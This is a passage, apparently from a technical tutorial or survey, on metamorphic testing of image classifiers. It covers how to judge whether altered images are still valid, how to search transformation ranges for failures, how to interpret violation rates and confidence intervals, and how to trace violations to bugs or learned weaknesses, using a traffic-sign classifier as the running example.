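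On ImageNet, the share of valid images that kept their class depended heavily on the object. With a diffusion model at the smaller of two strengths, human judges still recognized 93% of the valid pizza images as pizzas, but only 49% of the valid teddy bear images as teddy bears. At the larger strength, the share of the model's images that were valid fell from 39% to 23% for house numbers but rose from 92% to 94% for teddy bears. The model redraws the picture instead of brightening or blurring it, so these percentages don't carry over to photometric changes. They do suggest that a limit that suits one class may fail for another in the same dataset.

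### Realism scores

Another family of measures rates how natural the altered pictures look. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, use one called learned perceptual image patch similarity, which compares a changed picture with its original through the internal features of a trained network. Arif and colleagues use the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in TestifAI, their tool for testing combinations of changes. KID passes a set of originals and a set of changed images through a network called Inception and compares the features it computes for each. If k is a measure of similarity between the features of two images, x and x′ are originals and y and y′ are changed images, the distance is

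$$\text{KID} = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)].$$

The score is close to 0 when original and changed images resemble each other as much as they resemble images from their own set, and it grows as the two sets become less alike. TestifAI can estimate the score for untested combinations, so a user can exclude unrealistic settings in advance.

Arif and colleagues compared two versions of one photograph, made with different combinations of changes whose severity levels both added up to 10. They considered the version with a KID of 0.043 probably valid, but not the one with 0.088. After looking at pictures from this dataset, they put the cut-off at roughly 0.06. Some pictures with a total severity as high as 14 still scored that low, so total severity is a poor guide to whether a picture is still usable.

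The KID score worked less well on another of their datasets, where some images were recognisable and others with the same score were not. Near the boundary, some images with higher scores were easier to identify than some with lower scores.

Such failures occur partly because KID describes a whole set of images changed in the same way. A brightness offset of 60 might leave 950 signs readable but wipe out the digits on 50 that were already overexposed. The set could still have a low score, so the 50 unreadable signs would stay in the test. A score for each image, such as Δ_v, avoids this problem but still has to be calibrated against people's answers. A network's features also may not depend on the details a driver uses to read a sign. The few pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8 have little effect on how natural a photograph looks.

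### Using people and scores together

Only people's answers can justify the claim that an image keeps its class, and only for the task and the kind of pictures they saw. Realism scores can help the tester choose which pictures to show them. For example, the tester can compute KID for 100 settings, show people a few pictures from the most natural and the most distorted settings, and take most of the pictures from the settings in between. Automatic validators are better suited to catching faults in the test program. For instance, an autoencoder trained on real signs may well flag an image whose pixel values wrapped round during brightening.

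If a full experiment is too expensive, the tester can show people only the pairs that violated the relation. With 1,000 pairs and a violation rate of 3%, that is 30 pictures. People should see the changed picture on its own, because they would know what to look for if they saw the sharp original beside it. This check removes false violations but misses unreadable signs on which the classifier kept its prediction. The tester should also show people a random sample of pairs that passed, particularly from the strongest settings.

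### Images near the boundary

People's accuracy usually falls gradually as an image is changed more, so they will disagree about whether some images are readable. Leaving those images out can make a test set look better than it is. In Riccio and Tonella's study, two people judged each of DeepXplore's 100 house-number images. Both accepted 52, both rejected 16, and they disagreed on 32. Without the disagreements, 77% of the images are valid. Maryam and colleagues count an image as valid only if both people accept it, which would make the figure 52%. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

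With five answers per picture, the tester could keep the pictures for which at least four people name the original class. If people are right 98.81% of the time on clear signs, this rule would discard about one clear sign in 700. If they are right 70% of the time on heavily blurred signs, about half of those pictures would still pass. Both estimates assume that all pictures of a kind are equally hard, which is never quite true. The tester counts every violation on the pictures that pass. Violations on pictures with two or three correct answers can be reported separately, since people also disagree about those pictures and the classifier isn't clearly at fault.

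A test plan should include pictures that hardly anyone can read if the camera will take them. Suppose people can read speed-limit signs at gains of 0.60 and above, but the camera's darkest pictures have a gain of 0.53. The relation that requires an unchanged class then covers gains from 0.60 to 1.88. Gains between 0.53 and 0.60 need a different relation, for instance that the classifier's highest score falls below the level at which the car acts on it. A classifier that still gives "80 km/h" a score of 0.95 on a black picture would fail this second test, while the first relation would not cover that picture.

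## Searching a range for failures

The mounting tolerances for the car's camera mean a sign can appear tilted by up to 8 degrees in either direction. The metamorphic relation covers every angle in that range, but a tester can run the classifier at only some of them. Suppose the classifier mistakes a 50 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign only when the tilt is between 6 and 7 degrees. Testing in 5-degree steps covers −5, 0 and 5 degrees, so it misses the failure. Testing in half-degree steps would find it at 6.5 degrees.

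### Grids and random samples

A grid tests evenly spaced values. It is certain to hit any unbroken stretch of failing angles at least as wide as its step, but a narrower stretch can fall between two test points. Random sampling gives no such guarantee. If the failing stretch is 1 degree wide and the range is 16 degrees, each random angle has a 1 in 16 chance of landing in it. The chance that 10 random angles include at least one failure is

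$$1-\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 48\%.$$

It takes 47 random angles to raise this to 95%, while a grid in 1-degree steps needs only 17 angles to be certain.

Random sampling compares better with a grid when several parameters vary at once. A grid with 17 values each of rotation, brightness and blur has 4,913 combinations. If a failure depends on blur alone, the grid covers only 17 blur widths, whereas 4,913 random combinations each include a different width. The tester can also stop a random search at any point and still have a fair sample of the whole range.

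### How often and whether at all

A search can estimate how often the prediction changes within the range, or it can look for any setting at all that changes it. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define a separate measure for each. In the notation used earlier, with 1[·] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, they are

$$\text{consistency} = E_{x,c}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(T(x;c))=f(x)]\big],$$

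$$\text{adversarial robustness} = E_x\big[\min_{c}\,\mathbf{1}[f(T(x;c))=f(x)]\big].$$

Consistency is the share of randomly chosen pairs on which the prediction stays the same. Adversarial robustness is the share of images on which the prediction stays the same at every permitted setting.

Consistency and adversarial robustness can differ widely. Suppose a tester rotates 100 signs to 16 angles each, and every sign fails at only one angle. The prediction holds on 1,500 of the 1,600 pairs, so consistency is about 94%, but adversarial robustness is 0 because no sign passes at every angle.

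Consistency is more useful for estimating how many signs the car will misread, provided that the settings occur in realistic proportions. A random sample is enough to estimate it, with a confidence interval. Adversarial robustness is harder to measure because a search may miss a failing setting, so it can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. Ruling out failures requires a proof or a check of every distinct image in the range.

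### Worst-case rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared several search methods. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. Their grid combined 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 settings per image. They also used worst-of-k, which needs less computation. For each image, they drew k random settings and kept the one on which the classifier did worst.

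Engstrom and colleagues also tried gradient search, which uses the classifier's internal numbers. It starts at a random setting and calculates which small change in the angle and shift would most increase the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's score for the correct class falls. It then makes that change and repeats the calculation, here 200 times. This works only if the image changes smoothly with the angle, so they used bilinear interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation changes the image in jumps, which leaves no slope to follow.

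These are the accuracies of ordinarily trained classifiers, in per cent:

| Setting chosen for each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Rotation only, one at random | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Rotation only, worst of 31 | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Rotation and shift, one at random | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Rotation and shift, gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
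| Rotation and shift, worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Rotation and shift, worst of 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search over rotations and shifts lowered accuracy about as much as a single random setting. Gradient search is very effective when an attacker can change each pixel separately, but with rotations and shifts the loss rises and falls many times across the range, and the search gets stuck on a low peak. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but large flat areas give the search no direction to follow.

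Ten random settings did much better because some images fail at many settings. If an image is misclassified at a fifth of the settings, ten random draws have an 89% chance of including at least one failure. The chance drops to about 10% if the image is misclassified at only one setting in a hundred. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images fail at only a small share of the settings, which explains why the full grid still found many more failures.

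They also found that an image's failing angles often lie in several separate ranges. A classifier can be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 14. A tester who searches for the smallest failing angle by repeatedly halving the interval between a pass and a failure may therefore miss an isolated failure at a smaller angle. Even the 31-angle grid has gaps of 2 degrees, so the true worst-case accuracies may be lower than those in the table.

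Losing the corners of the images does not explain the results. In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black background, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new classifiers on them. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 15.4%, lower than before. The range matters more for the sign classifier, because 30 degrees is far beyond the 8 degrees its camera allows.

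Training can improve average accuracy while barely improving worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to ImageNet training, accuracy at a random setting rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy at the worst of the 775 settings rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random settings raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8%. Measuring accuracy only at random settings would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

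### Newer models

Shifman and Weiss tested more recent networks, but with shifts instead of rotations. They cut a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel image and then moved the square slightly, so real scenery entered at one edge as it left at the other. This imitates a small turn of the camera and creates no black borders. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 and open-CLIP are networks pre-trained on very large image collections, and ConvNeXt-L is a more modern design than ResNet50. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same:

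| Model | 1 pixel, random | 1 pixel, worst | 9 pixels, random | 9 pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 91.6 | 69.8 |
| open-CLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 84.2 |

DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L are clearly steadier than ResNet50, but open-CLIP is not, so a huge training set doesn't solve the problem by itself. Worst-case shifts also still change more predictions than random ones. At a shift size of 9 pixels, DINOv2 changes its prediction on about 4% of random shifts, but for 16% of the images, at least one permitted shift changes the prediction.

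The evidence on rotation is less direct. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether models that accept both images and text could tell how far each of 350 images had been rotated. Leading models reliably recognised upright and upside-down images but confused 90-degree rotations with 270-degree ones. A model could misjudge the rotation and still recognise a rotated sign, so the result doesn't establish a violation rate.

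*Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) describes a separate search for the worst rotation angle on each image. The systems tested mark the abnormal parts of an object rather than classify the whole image. Their worst angles were spread almost evenly over the circle, so a tester could not have found one bad angle on a few images and reused it for the rest. The test objects had no natural upright position, though, and the worst angles may be less evenly spread for traffic signs, which do have one.

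### Learning which changes to try

Grids and simple random samples take no account of earlier results. Spieker and Gotlieb use them to choose the next test, with a method called a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Here each arm is a transformation, and the context is a description of the source image. One round goes as follows:

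1. The program draws a source image and runs it through a separate trained network, which describes it in 512 numbers.
2. From these numbers, the main bandit chooses one of seven transformations.
3. If the choice is rotation or shearing (slanting the image), a second bandit chooses the angle.
4. The program runs the classifier on the follow-up image and compares the prediction with the original one.
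5. The main bandit receives a reward of 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if not, and both bandits update their estimates of which choices pay.

In 10% of rounds the program chooses at random, so that it continues to try options that have paid badly so far.

The angle bandits have a different reward, because large angles would otherwise nearly always win. A failure at 5 degrees in either direction earns 10,000, and each further 5-degree step halves the reward:

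$$r(\theta) = \frac{10{,}000}{2^{\,|\theta|/5-1}}.$$

The reward for a failure is 5,000 at 10 degrees, about 313 at 30 degrees and less than 0.1 at 90 degrees. Suppose that predictions change on 4% of similar images at 5 degrees, 12% at 10 degrees and 40% at 30 degrees. The average rewards are then 400, 600 and 125, so the bandit learns to choose 10 degrees most often. It does not find the smallest angle that causes a failure for each image, because each pass over the data tests an image only once.

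On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier's accuracy was 96.6% before any change, 72.9% after randomly chosen changes and 54.0% after changes chosen by the bandit. Trying all 59 transformations and angles on every image would have taken 590,000 follow-up tests instead of 10,000. The bandit's advantage over random choice is smaller when measured by time, because a round took 0.1 seconds with the bandit and 0.06 without it. Per second of computing, the bandit lowered accuracy only about 8% more than random choice did. With the slower object detector, where a round took 0.63 seconds instead of 0.56, most of the advantage remained.

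Some of the gain also comes from more often choosing transformations that cause many failures, such as turning the image upside down. For the car, the tester should first remove transformations like this one, or the program will spend its time on images the camera can't produce. The failures the bandit finds also can't be used directly to estimate how often the classifier fails on the road, because the program favours settings that cause failures.

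### Searching with a population

*DeepEvolution*, a tool by Ben Braiek and Khomh, varies several parameters continuously, whereas bandits choose from a fixed list of settings. It writes each combination of changes as a list of numbers, one for each parameter, such as the brightness factor and the rotation angle. It starts with ten lists, scores each one, and creates new lists by moving towards good ones or jumping elsewhere. It repeats this ten times. Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven versions of the procedure, several modelled on the behaviour of animals such as bats and whales.

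The score is the number of neurons (small computing units in the network) that the altered image activates and the original did not, plus ten times the number it activates that no earlier test had. This measures failure only indirectly. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where tests that run more of the code tend to find more faults.

Starting from 100 images of handwritten digits, the seven versions found between 774 and 3,601 misclassified follow-up images. The version based on bats activated the largest share of neurons, 96.4%, but found only 963 failures. The version based on whales activated slightly fewer neurons, 95.9%, and found the most failures. Activating more neurons therefore doesn't reliably find more failures, a criticism Arif and colleagues also make of such methods. Ben Braiek and Khomh didn't compare these counts with those from a random search, so their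 results don't show how much the guidance helped.

*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* describes a search that scores failures directly. It tests BLIP and CLIP, two models that combine images with text, on 30 underwater photographs. The search program looks for changes to the image that are as small as possible but alter the output as much as possible. It measures the size of a combination by

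$$\sum_j \frac{|\theta_j-\theta_j^n|}{\theta_j^{\max}},$$

where θⱼⁿ is the value that leaves the image unchanged and θⱼᵐᵃˣ the largest permitted deviation. Rotation can reach 5 degrees and zoom 30%, so a 2-degree rotation with a 15% zoom counts as 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

The two aims conflict, so there is usually no single best combination. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, keeps a set of combinations in which none is both smaller and more damaging than another. For CLIP, it found better sets than random search on 16 of the 30 images and worse sets on 1. For BLIP, it found better sets on 11 and worse sets on 7, so the case for using it there is much weaker.

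It did find simpler failures. About 75% of its combinations for BLIP contained only one change, and 93% of those altered the output, compared with 38% of the single changes in the random search. But for BLIP, a difference in the number of objects of any kind counts as a violation, and zooming caused violations most often. Some of these violations may be false, because zooming in can push a fish out of the frame, which makes a lower count correct.

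### Predicting combined changes

Testing every combination soon requires a very large number of images. In *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring*, Wildandyawan and Nishi (2020) applied every combination of six changes, at three levels each, to ten images of digits, which gave 7,290 follow-up images. The same grid would turn the 12,630 test images of the German traffic-sign benchmark into 9.2 million.

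TestifAI, the tool by Arif and colleagues, runs only the simpler combinations and predicts the rest. The 216 combinations of three changes at six levels divide up like this:

| Changes applied | Number of tests | What TestifAI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | runs it |
| One | 15 | runs them |
| Two | 75 | runs them |
| Three | 125 | predicts them |

(This assumes a fixed order of changes. If every order counted separately, there would be 916 tests.)

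If the changes act independently, their scores multiply, as in the earlier example of two changes with scores of 90% and 80%. Adding a third change with a score of 70% gives

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504,$$

or about half. The tests with two changes make it possible to check the assumption.

The product slightly overstates the damage because each of the three scores already includes the classifier's mistakes on unaltered images. If the classifier is right on 97.6% of unaltered images, counting those mistakes only once raises the prediction to 0.529.

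Since real changes often interact, TestifAI trains a random forest on the 90 tests with one or two changes. A random forest combines the answers of a set of decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the severity levels. Each training example pairs a combination of levels with whether the classifier was right on one image. The forest then estimates the share of correct predictions for the other combinations.

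Arif and colleagues checked the estimates by running all 216 tests on four image tasks and one text task. One of the image tasks used the German traffic signs, with darkening, video-coding errors and blur. More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.1 of the measured score, but this figure slightly overstates the forest's accuracy because it includes the 90 tests the forest was trained on. A stricter check used the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at level 3 or above, none of which were in the training data. The forest's estimate of their average score was off by at most 0.109.

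Skipping the 125 tests cuts the number of classifier runs by 58%, from 2.73 million to about 1.15 million for the traffic signs. TestifAI can save more by testing images in batches of 100 and stopping once the scores of successive batches differ by less than 0.005, which at this batch size means they are identical. Arif and colleagues put the total saving at 60 to 80%.

The predictions were less accurate for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images each, than for road scenes and text, with 1,000 examples each. More data evidently doesn't help much if severe changes combine in irregular ways. The method can also miss failures that occur only when all three changes are combined. For example, a sign might remain readable under any two of darkness, blur and bad compression, but not under all three. Running some of the three-change tests improves the predictions, though the tester has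 to guess which ones will be informative.

TestifAI estimates how often the classifier is right, so a high score for a combination doesn't rule out failures on individual images or at strengths between the levels. The scores are more useful for deciding where to test next. If the sign classifier must be right on at least 80% of images under every combination, the tester can start with the combinations whose predicted scores are between 0.7 and 0.9, because an error of 0.1 could change whether they pass.

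## Reading the results: violation rates, errors and causes

When the search is finished, the tester has a list of image pairs, each marked as a violation or not. The share of violations is not the classifier's error rate, and it doesn't show what needs repair. To find out either, the tester needs labels for some of the images and has to look at individual failures.

### A thousand signs before and after

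Suppose a tester darkens 1,000 labelled photographs of signs by the same gain and runs the sign classifier on both versions. These figures are invented, as an illustration:

| Prediction before | Prediction after | Images | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 890 | holds |
| right | wrong | 50 | violated |
| wrong | right | 15 | violated |
| wrong | a different wrong class | 10 | violated |
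| wrong | the same wrong class | 35 | holds |

Accuracy falls by 3.5 points, from 94.0% to 90.5%, but 7.5% of the pairs violate the relation. The violation rate is higher than the drop in accuracy because the drop is only the net change, here 50 new mistakes minus 15 corrections.

The classifier makes 95 mistakes on the darkened images. The test exposes 60 of them and misses the 35 on which the classifier repeats its original mistake. A pass is therefore only weak evidence that the original prediction is right, which it is for 96.2% of the pairs that pass and 94.0% of all pairs. The original prediction is wrong in a third of the violations (25 of 75).

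### Choosing the denominator

The 7.5% is the share of all images that produced violations. Some testers start only from images the classifier gets right, as Maryam and colleagues did. In the example, this gives 50 violations out of 940, or 5.3%. The lower figure measures how often darkening makes a correct prediction wrong, so it leaves out the 25 violations on signs the classifier had already misread. The tester needs labels to calculate it.

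When each image has several follow-ups, the tester can count pairs, as in consistency, or images, as in adversarial robustness. Pei and colleagues report both for MobileNet, a small image classifier, under median smoothing, a blur that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. They tried four neighbourhood sizes. On ten images, an average of 1.8 of the four sizes changed the prediction, which is 45% of pairs. On 100,000 images, at least one size changed the prediction for 71.5% of the images. The samples differ, but most of the gap between 45% and 71.5% comes from counting pairs in one case and images in the other.

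A count of violations alone is even harder to interpret. When Pei and colleagues widened the rotation range for a steering network from 2 to 3 degrees in either direction, the average number of violations per image rose from 1,361 to 3,573. Part of that increase occurred because the wider range contains more distinct rotated images.

An overall violation rate also depends on the mix of tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) divides the number of violations by the number of test groups, each made up of two or more runs of a model. The rate was 18% across all 549,548 groups but 12% for question answering. If question answering had made up a larger share of the tests, the overall rate would have been lower even with the same models.

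### Confidence intervals

A rate measured on 1,000 images is an estimate of the rate on all similar images. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate and n the number of independent tests, the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 75 violations in 1,000 tests it runs from 6.0% to 9.3%. The 3.5-point fall in accuracy has an interval of about 1.9 to 5.1 points, which takes into account that the same images appear before and after.

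A test run with no violations puts an upper bound on the violation rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 independent tests without a violation is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 clean tests the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For n clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

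These calculations assume independent tests, but 16 rotations of one photograph are not independent because they share the same sign, light and background. If the classifier reads the sign easily at 3 degrees, it will probably read it at 4. If the 300 clean tests were about 19 signs at 16 angles each, and every angle of a sign gave the same verdict, the tester would have only 19 independent results, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 15%. That is the extreme case, so the correct bound lies somewhere between the two. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per sign, such as whether any angle failed, and base the interval on the number of signs. Several photographs of the same physical sign should also count as one sign.

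Consecutive video frames are also not independent tests. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks that approximate physical simulations. One network violated a relation on all ten frames of a simulated flow. Ten violations in ten independent tests would give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the violation rate, but these frames were consecutive, so they provide less evidence. Where results were not independent, the paper labelled the counts as descriptions of the cases tested.

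### Four causes of a violation

Dwarakanath and colleagues observe that developers almost always blame a wrong output on poor training data and go on to collect more. More data won't help if the cause is a bug. For a violation on the sign classifier, the tester can check four causes:

| Cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The follow-up image is invalid | Show it to people without the original | They cannot name the sign, or they name a different one |
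| The image-processing code is faulty | Run the test with a change of zero | The scores differ from the original scores |
| The source image was near a class boundary | Compare its two highest scores | They are close, and other slight changes also alter the class |
| The classifier has learned a weakness | Repeat the test on other clear images of that class | Many fail in the same way, although their original scores were far apart |

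Invalid images are easy to overlook because a classifier doesn't reject them. For example, an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car still outputs an animal. Riccio and Tonella contrast this with a square-root function, which should report an error when it receives a negative number.

The zero-change check works because an offset or angle of 0 should leave every pixel unchanged. If the scores change, the test program may be compressing the follow-up image when it saves it, or swapping the red and blue channels. The check misses bugs that appear only at other settings, such as pixel values that wrap round after 255. The tester can catch these by working out a few pixel values by hand. A violation caused by a bug in the test program is a false alarm, but a bug in the classifier's own image preparation is a real fault that would affect the car.

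If a classifier scores a sign 0.48 for "50 km/h" and 0.45 for "80 km/h", almost any alteration might change the predicted class, so a failure under darkening is weak evidence of a problem with dark pictures. The failure is still useful to know about, because the classifier was close to a mistake on the original picture. The causes can also overlap, since a classifier trained on few dark pictures may place many dark signs near the boundary between two classes.

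Violations sometimes occur because a relation doesn't suit certain inputs. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) note that testers have to distinguish these violations from bugs manually, and propose a method that gives them hints. *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023) uses the tool MetaTrimmer to find the inputs on which a relation holds and limit the relation to them. If the sign classifier's violations are concentrated in overexposed photographs, that might justify excluding photographs whose brightest pixels would clip.

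Restricting the relation in this way can also hide a real weakness. If the classifier fails mainly on signs in shade, a rule that limits the relation to sunlit signs would remove those failures from the report. The tester needs a reason for the exclusion that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as that people can't read the excluded pictures.

A car's camera system may also contain several networks, such as a detector that finds the sign and crops it out, and a classifier that identifies it. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) checks a separate relation for each network and warns against blaming the first one that fails. The detector might shift its box by a few pixels, which its relation allows, but cut off part of a digit and cause the classifier's mistake. *SETA* scores each network by the share of system failures in which it violated its relation. In this example, a tester using the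 score alone would still blame the classifier. To find the real cause, the tester can crop the sign from the follow-up image at the box's original position and run the classifier again.

### Searching for bugs in the code

Dwarakanath and colleagues wanted relations whose violation would indicate a fault in the code, and tried them on two programs. The first recognises handwritten digits in 8-by-8-pixel images with a support vector machine (SVM), a method that learns boundaries between classes. An SVM compares images using a formula called a kernel, and they tested the program with a linear kernel and a non-linear one called RBF. The second program is ResNet-32, a neural network that sorts the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes.

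| Program | Change | Images changed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Shuffle the pixels, in the same way everywhere | training and test | same class and score |
| SVM | Shuffle the order of the training images | training | same class and score |
| SVM, RBF kernel | Add a constant to every pixel | training and test | same class and score |
| SVM, linear kernel | Multiply a test image by 2 and by 3 | test | three evenly spaced scores |
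| ResNet | Reorder the red, green and blue channels | training and test | nearly the same loss |
| ResNet | Rotate by quarter turns or swap rows and columns | training and test | nearly the same loss |
| ResNet | Normalise the image before the program does | test | same class and loss |
| ResNet | Multiply every pixel by a positive constant | test | same class and loss |

Some of these changes look like ordinary brightness and rotation tests, but they test something else. The RBF kernel compares two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ by

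$$K(x_i,x_j)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}.$$

Adding the same constant to both images doesn't change the difference between them, so the comparison, the training and the scores must all stay the same. This holds for any set of images, including random noise. If a score changes by more than rounding can explain, the program doesn't implement its formula correctly.

The last relation in the table is exact for a similar reason. ResNet subtracts each image's average μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, so a gain k cancels:

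$$\frac{kx-\mu(kx)}{\sigma(kx)}=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}.$$

A correct program passes this test even if its network copes badly with real changes in light, provided the multiplied values are not clipped. In the usual brightness test, only the test picture changes and no formula in the program guarantees the same class, so the violation rate mostly measures the trained model. The same distinction applies to rotation. Turning all training and test images by 90 degrees tests the training program, while turning one test image by 3 degrees tests what the network has learned.

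The quarter-turn and channel relations hold only approximately, because training starts from random numbers and can produce slightly different networks. Dwarakanath and colleagues therefore measured the standard deviation of the test loss across the variants. It never exceeded 4.8 in correct code, and they counted a bug as caught if it exceeded 9.

The researchers created bugs with a tool that changes one line of a program at a time, for example by turning a plus into a minus. After they removed changes that crashed the program or had no effect, six bugs remained for the SVM and 16 for ResNet. The relations caught all six SVM bugs with each of the two kernels and eight of the ResNet bugs. Counting the SVM bugs once per kernel, that is 20 of 28, the 71% the researchers report.

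The 71% figure includes the six SVM bugs twice, once for each kernel. Counting them once gives 14 of 22, or 64%. All six read the labels from the wrong column of a file, and shuffling the pixels was enough to expose every one. The 50% for ResNet is therefore more informative about neural networks. The tests caught none of the four bugs that altered the network's structure. Two of the eight ResNet bugs they caught had a spread of 9.1, so a threshold of 10 would have missed them. The two relations that need no retraining caught two bugs, including one that the others missed.

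*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) questions whether bugs inserted in this way are as hard to find as real ones. It also argues that the method's usual assumption, that tests which catch simple errors also catch complex ones, is unlikely to hold in computer vision. The 71% is best read as a result for these particular bugs.

### Comparing many training runs

Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random numbers used in training and ran everything on CPUs, because GPUs gave varying results even with those numbers fixed. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, avoid this restriction by training many networks and comparing the two groups statistically.

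Researchers tested two programs that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each relation, they trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on changed ones, then compared the two groups' predictions on each of 624 test images. The seven changes were a slight Gaussian blur, a 180-degree rotation, a flip, a mirror image, sharpening, scattered dots and a small rectangle near the border.

The simplest comparison takes a majority vote in each group and reports a violation if the votes differ. It can miss large changes. If 29 of 30 networks predict pneumonia before the change and 17 of 30 after it, both majorities say pneumonia, although chance would hardly ever produce such a difference. Rehman and Izurieta therefore also compared the class counts, with a chi-square test or Fisher's exact test, and the average scores, with a t-test and a permutation test. They inserted seven bugs into each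 program. These are the numbers caught:

| Relation and program | Majority vote | Class counts | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, first program | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Blur, second program | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Rotation, first program | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Rotation, second program | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All seven relations, either program | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Six of seven is 86%, but with so few bugs the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97%. The bug that survived in each program made every network give all test images the same class and the same scores, like the sign classifier that always answers "50 km/h". Li and colleagues found that their tests missed a similar fault in a flow simulation network. When they set one component of the flow's velocity to zero at up to 99% of the points, a relation about reordering the points exposed the fault in all six trained versions. None of their relations exposed it when they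 set that component to zero everywhere, because reordering identical values changes nothing.

False alarms are a larger worry because Rehman and Izurieta test each image at the 5% level and describe no correction for testing 624 of them. Even if a change made no difference, about 31 images would cross that threshold by chance. They did check beforehand that the changes had no significant effect on the accuracy of the bug-free programs, but average accuracy can stay the same while individual images cross the threshold. A tester could require well over 31 violations, or run the same comparison on two groups of networks trained on identical data to see how many false alarms occur by chance.

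Each relation requires 60 training runs. A tester who only wants to know how one trained sign classifier performs on dark pictures doesn't need them, because that classifier normally gives the same output for the same picture.

### Verdicts beyond pass and fail

Li and colleagues use six verdicts, because a violation means little if the relation didn't apply or the measurement was too coarse. Applied to the sign classifier, they might look like this:

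| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Pass | The class stays the same |
| Fail | The class of a readable sign changes |
| Skip | The source photograph was already overexposed, so the test does not apply |
| Outside the relation's domain | Rotation has turned "keep right" into a different sign |
| Numerical tolerance | A score moves by less than it does between identical runs |
| Inconclusive | The log does not record the random angle of a motion blur |

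They also screen each relation before running it, and then keep it, reject it, defer it until there is more evidence, or keep it only as a stress test because its conditions hold approximately.

One of Li and colleagues' relations requires a mirrored flow around a cylinder to produce a mirrored prediction. The network failed it on all ten frames mentioned earlier. But the cylinder sat 7.2 millimetres off centre, and the mirrored grid points did not line up with the originals, so the geometry could have contributed to the failure. They treated this test as a stress test and built a second, perfectly symmetrical grid. The network failed on that grid too, with an error slightly larger than the prediction itself, and they could attribute this failure to the network.

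They therefore rate each result on two scales: how badly the network violates the relation, and how far the changed input lies outside the conditions where the relation holds. Only a large violation well inside those conditions counts against the network. The second scale's units differ between relations, so its values can't be averaged or ranked across relations.

Excluding unreadable images changes the violation rate. Suppose a classifier produces 75 violations on 1,000 darkened signs, a rate of 7.5%. If 40 of the signs are unreadable and 15 of the violations are among them, the rate on the rest is 60 out of 960, or 6.3%. The tester should set the exclusion rule before seeing the verdicts and apply it to passes as well as violations. Otherwise it is too easy to find a reason to exclude each violation.

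### Retraining on the failures

If violations come from a weakness the classifier learned from data, developers can add the failed images to the training set. Pei and colleagues did this with VGG-16, an image classifier, for averaging blur, brightness and small shifts. They retrained one version on violations made from the ten images later used for testing, and another on violations made from different images. Retraining cut the average number of violations by up to 60.2% overall, and by up to about 60% in the second version, which is the fairer test. However, many violations remained, and the test used only ten images.

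Each training image needs a correct label, which a violation doesn't provide. Someone has to label the failures and remove the unreadable ones, or the classifier will learn to assign labels to signs that nobody can read. In the example of the thousand signs, using the prediction on the source image as the label would mislabel 25 of the 75 violations, and retraining would teach the classifier those mistakes.

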